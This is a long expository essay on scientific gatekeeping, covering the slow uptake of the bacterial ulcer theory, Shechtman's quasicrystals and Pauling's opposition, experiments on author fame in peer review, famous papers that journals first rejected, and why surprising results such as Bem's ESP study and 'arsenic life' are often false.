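In 1996 many doctors were still giving ulcer patients acid-reducing drugs instead of antibiotics. Some patients learned about the new treatment from newspapers and television and had to tell their doctors about it. Thagard suggests that many doctors did not read reports of trials and relied on newsletters and drug companies' announcements. Some also had practical reasons to hesitate. The new treatment could require 15 pills a day and cause nausea and diarrhoea, while the older drugs made most patients feel better.

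Thagard found that drug companies "mounted no resistance" to the theory, although Liberty notes that *The New York Times* was particularly harsh about them when it reported the Nobel Prize. The companies that sold cimetidine and ranitidine stood to lose from a permanent cure. Drug companies may have slowed the theory's spread just by having no reason to promote it. The antibiotics were old and cheap, so no company could expect large profits from paying for trials or advertising the results to doctors.

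The bacterial explanation also had commercial backing. The drug companies Gist-Brocades and Pfizer helped fund the Perth trial, and Gist-Brocades made a bismuth treatment for ulcers. The Australian Academy of Science's *Professor Barry Marshall, gastroenterologist* describes a partnership that Marshall began with Procter & Gamble in 1985, and by 1996 he had an interest in two companies developing breath tests for the infection. These interests gave sceptics a reason to want confirmation from other groups, which the trials in Houston and Austria provided.

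## Quasicrystals and the influence of famous scientists

In 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist, discovered a metal alloy with a symmetry that crystallographers thought impossible in a crystal. Linus Pauling, an American chemist with two Nobel Prizes, argued for years that Shechtman was wrong. The finding still spread quickly among physicists and in Europe, though Pauling's opposition may have kept many American crystallographers from studying it. Experiments give clearer evidence that reputation affects peer review. Reviewers judge the same manuscript far more favourably when they see a famous author's name.

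### Why fivefold symmetry seemed impossible

Crystallographers used to define a crystal as a solid whose atoms form a pattern that repeats regularly in three dimensions. Such a pattern can look the same after a half, a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but not after a fifth. Similarly, squares and regular hexagons can cover a floor, but regular pentagons leave gaps.

The proof is short, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives a version of it in *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011). Suppose a repeating pattern had fivefold axes, which are lines around which one can turn the whole pattern by 72° without changing it. There must be some smallest distance between parallel axes. Call it a, and take two axes, A and B, that are this far apart. Turning the pattern by 72° around A carries B to a new place, and turning it by 72° the other way around B carries A to a new place. Both new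 places must also be fivefold axes, and the distance between them is

distance = a × (1 − 2 cos 72°) ≈ 0.38a

This is less than the smallest possible distance, so the pattern cannot exist. For quarter turns, the same formula gives exactly a, so there is no contradiction.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to patterns that repeat. Crystallographers identified crystals by diffraction, sending X-rays or electrons through a solid and recording where they came out. A repeating pattern of atoms produces sharp spots. Crystallographers had come to believe that only a repeating pattern could, which Gratias and Quiquandon call a "widely accepted fallacy" in *Discovery of quasicrystals* (2019). Sharp spots with fivefold symmetry therefore looked like a contradiction.

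### From the microscope to publication

On 8 April 1982, Shechtman was at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using an electron microscope to study an alloy of aluminium and manganese that his colleagues had cooled very rapidly. He saw a diffraction pattern with rings of ten sharp spots and wrote "10 Fold ???" in his notebook. These patterns look the same after half a turn, so an axis of fivefold symmetry produces ten spots. He tilted the sample and found more fivefold axes, along with threefold and twofold ones, arranged as in an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces.

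Colleagues told him he was probably looking at twins, which are ordinary crystals that have grown together at fixed angles. Five wedge-shaped crystals that meet along a line can appear to have fivefold symmetry. Shechtman knew about twins but found no sign of them. In an interview quoted by the American radio station KIOS (2011), he recalls that the head of his research group called him a "disgrace" and asked him to leave. Gratias and Quiquandon, in a less dramatic account, write that Shechtman wanted an explanation before he published, that nobody could offer one, and that he did other work until he returned to Israel in 1983.

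In 1984 Ilan Blech, one of Shechtman's former professors, devised a rough model of randomly connected icosahedra that produced similar spots. He and Shechtman sent a manuscript to the *Journal of Applied Physics*, which rejected it because the subject seemed too narrow for its readers. According to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals*, the manuscript was a long account of every form of the alloy Shechtman had observed. John Cahn, a famous materials scientist who had brought Shechtman to the institute, also thought it gave the main finding too little emphasis. Shechtman, Blech, Cahn and the French crystallographer Denis Gratias then wrote a three-page paper about that finding alone. *Physical Review Letters* received it in October and published it in November.

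The journal's rejection is therefore weak evidence of a novelty penalty. The reviewer apparently took the paper for a specialised study of an alloy, and the authors had made the important part easy to miss. Cahn's name may have helped the new version, but the paper had also become much clearer, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much his name mattered.

Five weeks later Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory they had already been developing, and named the new solids quasicrystals. The atoms in a quasicrystal are arranged by an exact rule, but the arrangement never repeats at regular intervals. One can make a one-dimensional version by drawing a sloping line across graph paper, marking the centre of every square it crosses, and moving each mark to the nearest point on the line. If the slope is an irrational number, the marks form a sequence of long and short gaps that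 never repeats. Mathematicians showed in 1985 that such patterns produce sharp diffraction spots.

Most of the ideas were already available. Roger Penrose had published a non-repeating tiling with fivefold symmetry in 1974, and the crystallographer Alan Mackay had shown that it would give sharp diffraction spots. Mackay had also warned that scientists might meet such a pattern and fail to recognise it. Shechtman's group did not know about this work.

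### Pauling's twins

Pauling remarked that there were no quasicrystals, "only quasiscientists", but he also made a claim that other scientists could test. In a letter to *Nature* in October 1985, he argued that the alloy consisted of ordinary cubic crystals that had grown together as twins.

| If the alloy consisted of twins | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| The symmetry would disappear in an area too small to include all the twins | It remained in areas only about 10 nanometres across |
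| Detailed images would show boundaries between the twins | Images made from January 1985 showed none |
| Each twin would produce rows of evenly spaced spots | No direction in the pattern had such rows |

The test in the first row could have missed twins much smaller than 10 nanometres. But crystals that small produce blurred spots, and the observed spots were as sharp as those from the best ordinary crystals. Much of this evidence was available before Pauling wrote his letter, and several research groups answered him in *Nature* in January 1986.

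Pauling then changed the details of his proposal. In *So-called icosahedral and decagonal quasicrystals are twins of an 820-atom cubic crystal* (1987), he suggested that the twins had a repeating unit of 820 atoms, and argued that this fitted the diffraction patterns and the microscope images. In *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals* (August 1991), he proposed a unit of about 12,100 atoms for one of the newer alloys.

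A larger repeating unit makes the theory easier to fit to data, because it allows spots in more places. The number of possible places grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms, so the 1991 unit allowed about 15 times as many as the 1987 one. With enough possible places, some will lie close to almost any observed spot, so a good fit is much weaker evidence for the theory.

Pauling's idea had some basis. Researchers have found ordinary crystals with large repeating units that contain the same clusters of atoms as quasicrystals, often in alloys of nearly the same composition. But diffraction easily distinguishes these crystals from quasicrystals, and Gratias and Quiquandon report that nobody confirmed the structures Pauling proposed.

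### How quickly the field changed its mind

In February 1985, Physics Today reported that the quasicrystal data might have "revolutionary implications" for the physics of solids. Scientists submitted about 300 papers on quasicrystals that year. *The Quasicrystal Caucus*, from Shechtman's university, the Technion, reports that the acclaim came mainly from physicists and mathematicians at first, and later from crystallographers. Similarly, microbiologists had welcomed the bacterial theory of ulcers before gastroenterologists did.

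Gratias and Quiquandon write that no scientific revolution was ever easier in Europe, but that most American crystallographers stayed out of the field for years. They blame the slow change in the official definition of a crystal mainly on American opposition led by Pauling. Gratias was one of the scientists Pauling attacked, so he is not a neutral witness. Specialists also had a reason to wait, because the original alloy formed only tiny grains, which were suitable for electron microscopy but not for the detailed X-ray and neutron studies that show where atoms are. Researchers made stable quasicrystals of a useful size from about 1987 and determined the structure of one in 1990.

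In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography redefined a crystal as any solid with "an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", meaning one made up mostly of sharp spots. The new definition did not require a repeating structure. Pauling died in 1994 without changing his mind, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. Pauling had a strong reputation in this subject after decades of work on crystal structures, but he still could not persuade most of the field. Other laboratories could make the alloy and look for twins themselves, so they did not have to rely on either man's judgement.

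### One manuscript under different names

Journal reviewers usually cannot repeat an experiment before judging it, so an author's name could influence them more. Huber, Inoua and colleagues tested this in *Nobel and novice* (2022), using a real finance manuscript by two authors at the same American university. Vernon Smith was a winner of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics with about 54,000 citations. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the manuscript, which was not available online.

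The main comparison was among reviewers whose invitation named no author. After agreeing to review, each received the manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 101 | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 110 | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith (laureate) | 102 | 22.6% | 58.8% |

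Suppose an editor sends the manuscript to two reviewers and rejects it if either recommends rejection. The manuscript would survive about 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's.

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the manuscript contained new information than those who saw no name, and those who saw Inoua's name agreed less strongly. Reviewers' ratings of novelty therefore depend partly on who they think wrote the paper, which is another reason to be cautious about using the ratings to measure novelty.

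Inoua's disadvantage would probably be smaller in ordinary review, where invitations often name the author. Huber and colleagues named the author in some of their invitations. Among researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when they saw Smith's name and 28.5% when they saw Inoua's. Those who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were less harsh, and their recommendations were no longer clearly worse than those for the anonymous version, but Smith still had an advantage.

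The experiment used only one manuscript, one journal and one pair of authors. The two names may also suggest different national or ethnic backgrounds, so part of Inoua's disadvantage might not be due to fame. The results cannot show whether Smith's reviewers were too generous or the anonymous group was too harsh, because nobody knows how good the manuscript was. Reviewers who knew Smith's earlier work could reasonably have trusted parts of the argument that they could not check.

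### Named and anonymous review at a conference

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared single-blind and double-blind review across 500 papers submitted to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group. The researchers used scores from the group that couldn't see this information to estimate each paper's quality, then tested whether fame improved its chances with the other group.

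For papers of the same estimated quality, having a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63, having an author from a top university by 1.58, and having one from a top technology company by 2.10. A paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance would have about a 41% chance with a famous author and about a 47% chance with an author from a top company.

The estimates may be too high, because the measure of quality was poor. Two anonymous reviewers' ratings of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38. If famous authors write better papers, and anonymous scores capture only part of the difference, the rest will look like an effect of fame. Reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to read. Those who could see names asked for 22% fewer papers and somewhat favoured top institutions, so the two groups may have differed in their interest in the papers they received.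 Tomkins and colleagues stopped the experiment before the final decisions, so they could not tell whether names changed which papers the conference accepted.

Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Tomkins and colleagues describe one in which the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to named or anonymous review. Anonymity made no significant difference for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see their names. In another, 119 reviewers judged an invented surgical study attributed to two past presidents of a professional academy. Reviewers who could see the names were more favourable.

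The best-known test is much weaker evidence. In the early 1980s Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology papers to the journals that had printed them, using invented authors at obscure institutions. The journals recognized three of the papers and rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under their original authors' names for comparison, and reviewers disagree so often that the journals might have rejected many of them even with those names.

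### Fields after an eminent scientist dies

The official definition of a crystal changed while Pauling was alive, so quasicrystals do not fit the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that earlier studies also found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. They asked instead whether eminent scientists affect who works in a field during more ordinary periods.

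They studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each one, they used an algorithm to group papers on closely related topics, which gave 3,076 small subfields. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields in which the leading scientist was still alive.

After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The increase was much larger among highly cited papers, reaching about 38% for the top 1%, and the number of rarely cited papers hardly changed. Most of the growth came from scientists who had previously done little or no work in the subfield. They addressed its central topics but drew on newer ideas and on literature from outside it.

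The dead scientists could seldom have blocked newcomers directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on NIH grant panels and three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. Newcomers' output rose by about 13% in subfields that had lost one of the more cited scientists, compared with 4% where the scientist was less cited. Their output also tended to rise less where the dead scientist's collaborators held influential positions, though many of these comparisons were too imprecise to be conclusive.

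This fits the claim that American crystallographers avoided quasicrystals while Pauling opposed them. But outsiders may also sensibly avoid a field because an excellent scientist is already doing the best work there. The subfield gained from the newcomers' papers, but they must have given up other work to enter it, so science as a whole may have gained less, or nothing, if they would have done equally good work elsewhere. Their papers also generally did not overturn earlier ideas, so the study is better evidence that eminent scientists discourage competition than that they suppress correct but heretical theories.

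### Reputation as a cheap filter

Nobody can read everything, and an author's record is quick to check. *The system of peer review tends to favour established names and institutions* (Ahuja, 2022) mentions the argument that favouring prominent authors is a reasonable short-cut because prizes are one sign of quality. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* cites a similar argument from the sociologist Robert Merton, that other scientists have already judged an eminent author's past work.

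An invented example shows the strength and weakness of this defence. Suppose famous scientists make 100 surprising claims, of which half are correct, and unknown scientists make 900, of which a tenth are correct. A reader would have to check two of the famous scientists' claims, on average, to find a correct one, and ten of the unknown scientists' claims. Checking only the famous scientists' claims saves a lot of work, but it misses 90 of the 140 correct claims.

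Reputation could also reasonably affect how readers interpret the same evidence. Suppose a reader initially gives a famous scientist's claim a 50% chance of being true and an unknown scientist's claim a 10% chance. An experimental result that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise these probabilities to 80% and about 31%. A careful reader could therefore believe one claim and doubt the other without being unfair to either author.

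This argument is strongest for a reader deciding what to look at, and weaker for a reviewer, who has the whole manuscript and is supposed to add a judgement based on the work itself. If reviewers rate papers higher because of the author's name, and editors and readers then do the same, they count the same reputation several times. An unknown author also has no way to earn a reputation if reviewers require one first. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* reports that, across 71 computer science conferences, newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences may have differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

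It is less clear whether unknown authors suffer more when their claims are unusual. Neither Huber and colleagues nor Tomkins and colleagues varied the novelty of the work. One would expect unusual claims to make things worse, since a surprising claim needs more trust. But Liang and colleagues found that prestigious authors had a smaller advantage in waiting times when their papers were disruptive, so fame may help less when the work is unusual.

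A record of good work is also an average, so it is weak evidence for any particular claim. Pauling's record was a good reason to take his twin theory seriously in 1985, but not to trust it over the microscope images. Reputation seems most useful when a claim is hard to check, as is often the case when funders choose people by their record, and least useful when a reviewer can examine the evidence directly.

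Hiding authors' names from reviewers would only partly reduce the problem. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that its journals would stop hiding names, because anonymity was hard to maintain and reviewers needed to know about authors' possible conflicts of interest. Tomkins and colleagues cite a study in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier papers. Anonymous review may therefore work least well for the famous authors whose names have the most influence.

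## Important papers that journals first rejected

Many scientists have a story about an important paper that a journal rejected. The best-known collections of these stories cover Nobel Prize discoveries and classic economics papers. They show that editors and reviewers sometimes reject excellent work, but often for reasons that had little to do with novelty. The collections cannot show how often journals make this mistake, because that requires knowing what happened to every paper a journal received. A study of three medical journals comes close to providing this information.

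### How researchers collected the cases

For *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) searched science laureates' autobiographies, Nobel lectures and interviews. He found 24 laureates who had trouble with editors or reviewers over prize-winning work, and 19 whose discoveries met scepticism from other scientists. Campanario counted a case only if the laureate had described it, which excluded a paper by the chemist Hartmut Michel even though *Nature* had admitted in print to rejecting it. Most of the evidence is therefore the laureates' own accounts.

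Gans and Shepherd (1994) collected similar accounts from economists in *How Are the Mighty Fallen*. They asked more than 140 leading economists, including every living winner of the Nobel Prize, to describe times when journals had rejected their papers. More than 60% replied, according to a passage Nielsen quotes in a blog post with the same title. Paul Krugman thanked Gans and Shepherd for the chance "to let off a bit of steam" and estimated that journals rejected 60% of his papers on the first try.

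Krugman's record may be a good one. The *American Economic Review* now accepts only about 5% of submissions, though he presumably sent papers to less selective journals too. Gans and Shepherd asked only about rejections, so the replies cannot show whether classic papers were harder to publish than ordinary ones.

### Krebs, Akerlof and Fermi

In June 1937 the biochemist Hans Krebs sent *Nature* a short report on the citric acid cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to release energy from food. The journal returned it five days later. Krebs shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 1953, and in 1988 an anonymous writer at *Nature* acknowledged the mistake.

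Campanario reproduces the rejection letter sent to Krebs. The editor wrote that the journal already had enough letters to fill its columns for seven or eight weeks, and offered to keep the report until the backlog cleared. Krebs did not want to wait, and *Enzymologia* published his paper within two months. *Nature* gave Lawrence Morley a similar reason for rejecting his explanation of the magnetic stripes on the sea floor. The letter to Krebs is not evidence that anyone found his idea too new, although an editor who recognised an important discovery would probably have made room for it.

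The economist George Akerlof's paper on used cars met stronger objections. It shows how a market can collapse when sellers know more than buyers. Suppose the values owners place on their used cars are spread evenly from zero upwards, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones will not pay $1,000. The same thing happens at any other price, so nobody trades.

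Akerlof (2003), in *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, recalls that the *American Economic Review* and the *Review of Economic Studies* both rejected "The Market for 'Lemons'" as trivial. The *Journal of Political Economy* rejected it with two careful reports arguing that it was wrong. The reviewers pointed out that traders manage to sort and sell eggs of different grades, and said that if the paper was correct, economics would be different. A fourth journal published it in 1970, and Akerlof shared the Nobel Prize in 2001.

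Two journals rejected George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" as trivial, missing how much it would change economics. Referees at a third objected that eggs are sorted and sold by grade, which was a reasonable point because grading is one way for a market to avoid collapse. They also objected that economics would be different if the paper were correct. That objection is closer to a novelty penalty, because it treats the size of the change as a reason to doubt the argument.

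This account depends on Akerlof's memory of letters he had received more than 30 years earlier. He considers whether he confused the reviewers' mention of eggs with an egg-grading comparison of his own, but thinks he did not. Other people's versions can be less accurate, as when Klein (2010), in *Before They Were Famous*, names the *Review of Economics and Statistics* instead of the *Review of Economic Studies*.

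The evidence is weakest for the most famous story, about the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1933 he proposed a theory of beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. CREF's *The Beta Rays* explains that Fermi thought a new force created the electron and a very light neutral particle, the neutrino, at the moment of decay. *Nature* supposedly rejected his paper because its speculations were "too remote from physical reality" to interest readers.

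San José State University repeats this wording but attributes the story only to "the available literature". Without the letter, we cannot know whether the editor used those words, or whether he thought the theory was wrong or just unsuitable for the journal. The case's absence from Campanario's collection is no reason to doubt it, because Fermi won his Nobel Prize for other work.

### What editors and reviewers objected to

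The reasons for rejection fall into four rough groups. Except for Akerlof's paper, the examples come from Campanario.

| Objection | Examples |
|---|---|
| The work was wrong | A reviewer said that superfluid helium-3 could not behave as its discoverers described; another doubted Robert Furchgott's experiments on how arteries relax; two thought Akerlof was mistaken |
| The work was trivial or unoriginal | Richard Ernst's new method for nuclear magnetic resonance; the scanning tunnelling microscope; John Polanyi's proposal for a new type of laser; Akerlof's paper, at two journals |
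| The presentation was poor | Murray Gell-Mann's term "curious particles"; the length of Furchgott's paper |
| The work did not suit the journal | Arne Tiselius's method for separating proteins, which was too "physical" for a biochemical journal; Kary Mullis's method for copying DNA, which *Science* thought belonged in a lesser journal |

The second group fits poorly with the usual complaint that journals reject papers for being too new. The *Journal of Chemical Physics* rejected Ernst's paper twice in 1965 because the editors thought it was not original enough. Ernst later admitted that even he and his co-author had not foreseen how much their simple idea would change the field. Shechtman's first manuscript on quasicrystals, in the fourth group, is a similar case because a journal considered it too narrow for its readers.

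Some objections were reasonable. Reviewers rejected a paper by Baruch Blumberg on the cause of hepatitis because it proposed another "candidate virus" when many already existed. If most earlier candidates had been wrong, it made sense to doubt the next one. *Physical Review Letters* rejected Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, an unusual electrical behaviour of very cold materials, after a reviewer found mistakes. Another journal told Frank Macfarlane Burnet that his work on antibodies had too little experimental support, and he collected more data before publishing it.

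Rejection may therefore have improved some of these papers, in which case the journals rejected weaker versions than the ones that became famous. This cannot explain every case, because Polanyi's paper appeared in another journal with exactly the same text.

Some objections are also hard to classify. All three reviewers of a paper that Thomas Cech sent to *Nature* criticised him for describing RNA as acting like an enzyme. Biologists believed that enzymes were proteins, so in objecting to his wording, the reviewers were objecting to the discovery.

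The reasons Campanario reports for the rejections are not enough to support his conclusion that most of the cases involved genuine resistance to new ideas. For several laureates, including Paul Boyer and Herbert Kroemer, his article does not say why the journal rejected the paper. Some rejections also did not last long. *Nature* published Paul Lauterbur's first paper on magnetic resonance imaging after he protested, and *Physical Review Letters* eventually published the paper on helium-3.

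### Why the lists give no error rate

A list of rejected classics includes only papers that later succeeded. Suppose journals receive 100 important papers and 9,900 ordinary ones, and reject 40 of the important papers and 7,920 of the ordinary ones. They have rejected 40% of the important papers and 80% of the ordinary ones, so their judgement is fairly good, even though the 40 mistakes would make an alarming list. If there had been only 50 important papers, the same 40 mistakes would be 80% of them, and the journals would be no better than chance at recognising important papers.

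People seldom tell stories about papers that deserved rejection, although there are probably many more of them. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed 456 manuscripts that a leading journal of social simulation rejected between 1997 and 2011. Most were later published, but only 10% appeared in a journal in the Web of Science, a large database of established journals. Lists of important papers that were first rejected also leave out good papers whose authors gave up, so these lists could make journals look better or worse than they are.

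### Three medical journals and their most cited submissions

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, avoided much of this problem by starting with submissions. They followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* about a decade earlier. The journals accepted only 62. In all, 808 eventually appeared in some journal, so the researchers could compare the decisions with later citations. The rest either never appeared or changed too much to trace.

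On average the journals judged well. Papers that editors rejected without outside review later received fewer citations than papers they rejected after review. Papers that reviewers scored lower also received fewer citations, whether or not the journals accepted them. But the journals rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without outside review.

The journals accepted 62 of the 808 papers, less than 8%. If they had chosen at random, they would probably have picked only about one of the top 14, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that they would have picked none. The result therefore gives no sign that the journals could recognise the most successful papers, but it is weak evidence that they were biased against those papers.

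The number of desk rejections is not surprising either. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that editors rejected 722 manuscripts without review, 76% of all rejections. At that rate, about 11 of 14 rejected papers would be desk rejections, and there were 12.

Siler and colleagues suggest that methods for raising a journal's average quality may also make it more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding work. This is plausible because an editor who avoids doubtful papers will reject some unusual successes along with many failures. But a highly cited paper is not necessarily unconventional, and editors at the 49 journals described earlier generally favoured novel manuscripts, even when deciding which to send for review.

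Desk rejections are also weak evidence of how expert reviewers judge papers, because the reviewers never see them. In *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals*, Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues (2026) found that editors at *Science* sent only 17.4% of submissions to full outside review between 2015 and 2020. The researchers could not know whether reviewers would have recommended some of the best of the other submissions or rejected them too.

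### What citations can prove

Citations are a reasonable sign of a paper's influence because they show how much other researchers used it, but they do not establish that it was correct or suited a particular journal. Many of the most cited papers in science describe widely used methods rather than major discoveries. A journal for practising doctors could sensibly reject a paper on a laboratory method that thousands of researchers later cited.

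Papers in prominent journals attract extra citations because of where they appear. This should have helped the 62 accepted papers, which makes their absence from the top 14 somewhat more striking. But authors may have improved the rejected papers before publishing them elsewhere, in which case later citations partly reflect work that the first journal never saw.

Editors may simply be unable to predict which papers will become highly cited. In a test published by the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research into journals, editors at the *British Medical Journal* predicted citations for manuscripts they had accepted or rejected. Their predictions agreed only weakly with the actual citations, scoring between 0.02 and 0.27 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They often expected few citations for papers that received many. If this is typical,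 any journal that accepts a small share of submissions will reject some future classics, even if its editors like new ideas.

A larger study in ecology is more favourable to journals. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) asked researchers where they had previously submitted 10,580 published papers. Only 3.8% of rejected papers later received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. This probably understates the number of mistaken rejections, because 78% of rejected papers moved to journals with lower impact factors, where the same work would attract fewer citations.

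Paine and Fox compared previously rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. They found that 9.2% of the rejected papers ranked in the top tenth for citations, close to the 10% expected if earlier rejection made no difference. But rejected papers received fewer citations on average than the journal's median paper, so the first journals had usually been right to doubt them. The survey covered only papers that were eventually published, and at the five journals where Paine and Fox could check, rejection rates based on authors' answers were only 58% to 71% of the true rates.

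## Surprising results that reviewers accepted too easily

Reviewers also accept work that turns out to be wrong. This is a particular risk with surprising findings, which are less likely to be true but more likely to interest a journal. In two well-known cases, reviewers at leading journals accepted claims that contradicted basic science. Researchers who repeated large numbers of published studies found that less dramatic failures are common.

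### Sensing the future

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published *Feeling the Future*, in which Daryl Bem, a prominent social psychologist, presented evidence that people can sense future events. Bem (2011) reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, that took standard psychological effects and reversed the order of events. In one memory experiment, students were better at recalling words that they practised only after the test.

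In another experiment, 100 students looked at two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. Students found erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and did no better than chance with other pictures. They made about 1,560 guesses about erotic pictures, so they got roughly 48 more right than expected by chance. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, each of which chance alone should produce less than 5% of the time.

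Carey (2011) reports in *Journal's Paper on ESP Expected to Prompt Outrage* that four reviewers decided Bem's ESP paper met the journal's standards. The journal's editor conceded that no known mechanism could explain the results. All four reviewers were social psychologists who would have recognised Bem's work, and none was a leading statistician. Some people familiar with the case thought his reputation had helped. Laura King, another editor at the journal, said the problem was that reviewers had treated the paper "like any other".

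The paper's reviewers accepted it even though they came from an unusually sceptical field. Bem cites a survey of 1,100 American professors in which 34% of psychologists said that such phenomena were impossible, compared with 2% of the other professors.

Other researchers mostly could not replicate the results. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists eight attempts, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. The journal rejected one failed replication because it did not publish replications, but it published another in 2012. Bem and several colleagues later combined many such experiments and estimated an effect about as large as the original one. But believers, including Bem, and sceptics found no effect when they ran a study together under stricter rules. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract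 Article* (2018) added this result in a 2023 update.

### Bacteria that seemed to use arsenic

All known living things need phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. In December 2010, *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues about bacteria from Mono Lake in California that seemed to use arsenic instead. NASA, which had helped fund the work, promoted it with a press conference about the search for extraterrestrial life.

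Reviewers accepted a report that bacteria kept growing when researchers gave them arsenic and withheld phosphate, the form of phosphorus that cells use. Critics soon pointed out that traces of phosphate could have contaminated the experiments and that a DNA backbone made with arsenic would be unstable. Astronomy's *Science retracts controversial ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports that later research found no arsenic built into the bacteria's DNA. Two attempts to replicate the findings failed, according to Science Chronicle's *At long last, Science retracts controversial, hyped up paper on ‘arsenic life’* (2025).

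*After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (Retraction Watch, 2025) recounts that criticism of the paper's methods began as soon as it appeared. Critics therefore could see the problem without new experiments, and reviewers could have asked for stronger evidence against contamination. *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good* (Sanders, 2025) blames reviewers and editors as well as the authors and journalists.

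*Science* retracted the paper in July 2025 without alleging fraud. The journal's editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, wrote that a retraction is appropriate when a paper's experiments do not support its main conclusions. The authors stand by their data, and one of them, Ariel Anbar, told KQED for *A science journal pulled a controversial study about a bizarre life form* that journals do not retract papers just because most scientists disagree with the interpretation. This dispute is about when a journal should retract a paper, and it adds no evidence for the original claim.

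### Why surprising results are more often false

King's remark about Bem's paper points to a general problem. If reviewers apply the same statistical standard to every claim, more of the surprising claims they accept will be false. The share of positive results that are true depends on three quantities:

share true = (p × power) / (p × power + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

Here p is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. The false-positive rate is the chance that a study finds an effect when none exists. The table assumes 1,000 hypotheses, 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate.

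| Hypotheses that are true | True positive results | False positive results | Share of positive results that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |

All the positive results in the table passed the same test, so a reviewer who looked only at the statistics could not tell which row a result came from. If an independent team replicates a result from the bottom row, the chance that it is true rises from 14% to 72%.

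The real figures may be worse, because researchers can often analyse their data in several ways and report whichever analysis gives a positive result. If this raises the false-positive rate to 20%, only 31% of positive results in the middle row are true, and 4% in the bottom row.

Bem's paper reported eight significant results and one failure in tests of whether people can sense the future. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that they can at one in a million. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, each significant result is 16 times as likely if the effect is real. All nine results together are about 900 million times as likely, which should persuade even this sceptic. Someone who still disbelieves must therefore doubt that the false-positive rate was 5%. If flexible methods had raised it to 60%, the nine results would be only about five times as likely if the effect were real, and the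 sceptic's one in a million would rise to about five in a million.

The paper gave reviewers some reason to ask whether the design had been fixed before the data came in. In the curtain experiment, 40 sessions used one mix of pictures, and 60 used another mix and a different method of randomising. Bem gave reasons for using two methods, and the change does not prove that he chose the design after seeing results. But a statistician might have asked for a new experiment with every choice fixed in advance.

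### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals had published in 2008, 97 of which had reported positive results. If all those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 should have appeared again, but only 35 of the 97 did (36%). The average effect was half its original size. Studies from the journal that later published Bem's paper had the lowest rate, 7 out of 31.

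A finding can be true even if a replication fails. The new study may have missed a real effect, or the effect may depend on conditions that nobody thought important. The average effect will also shrink somewhat when researchers repeat only positive results, because some of those results are lucky overestimates.

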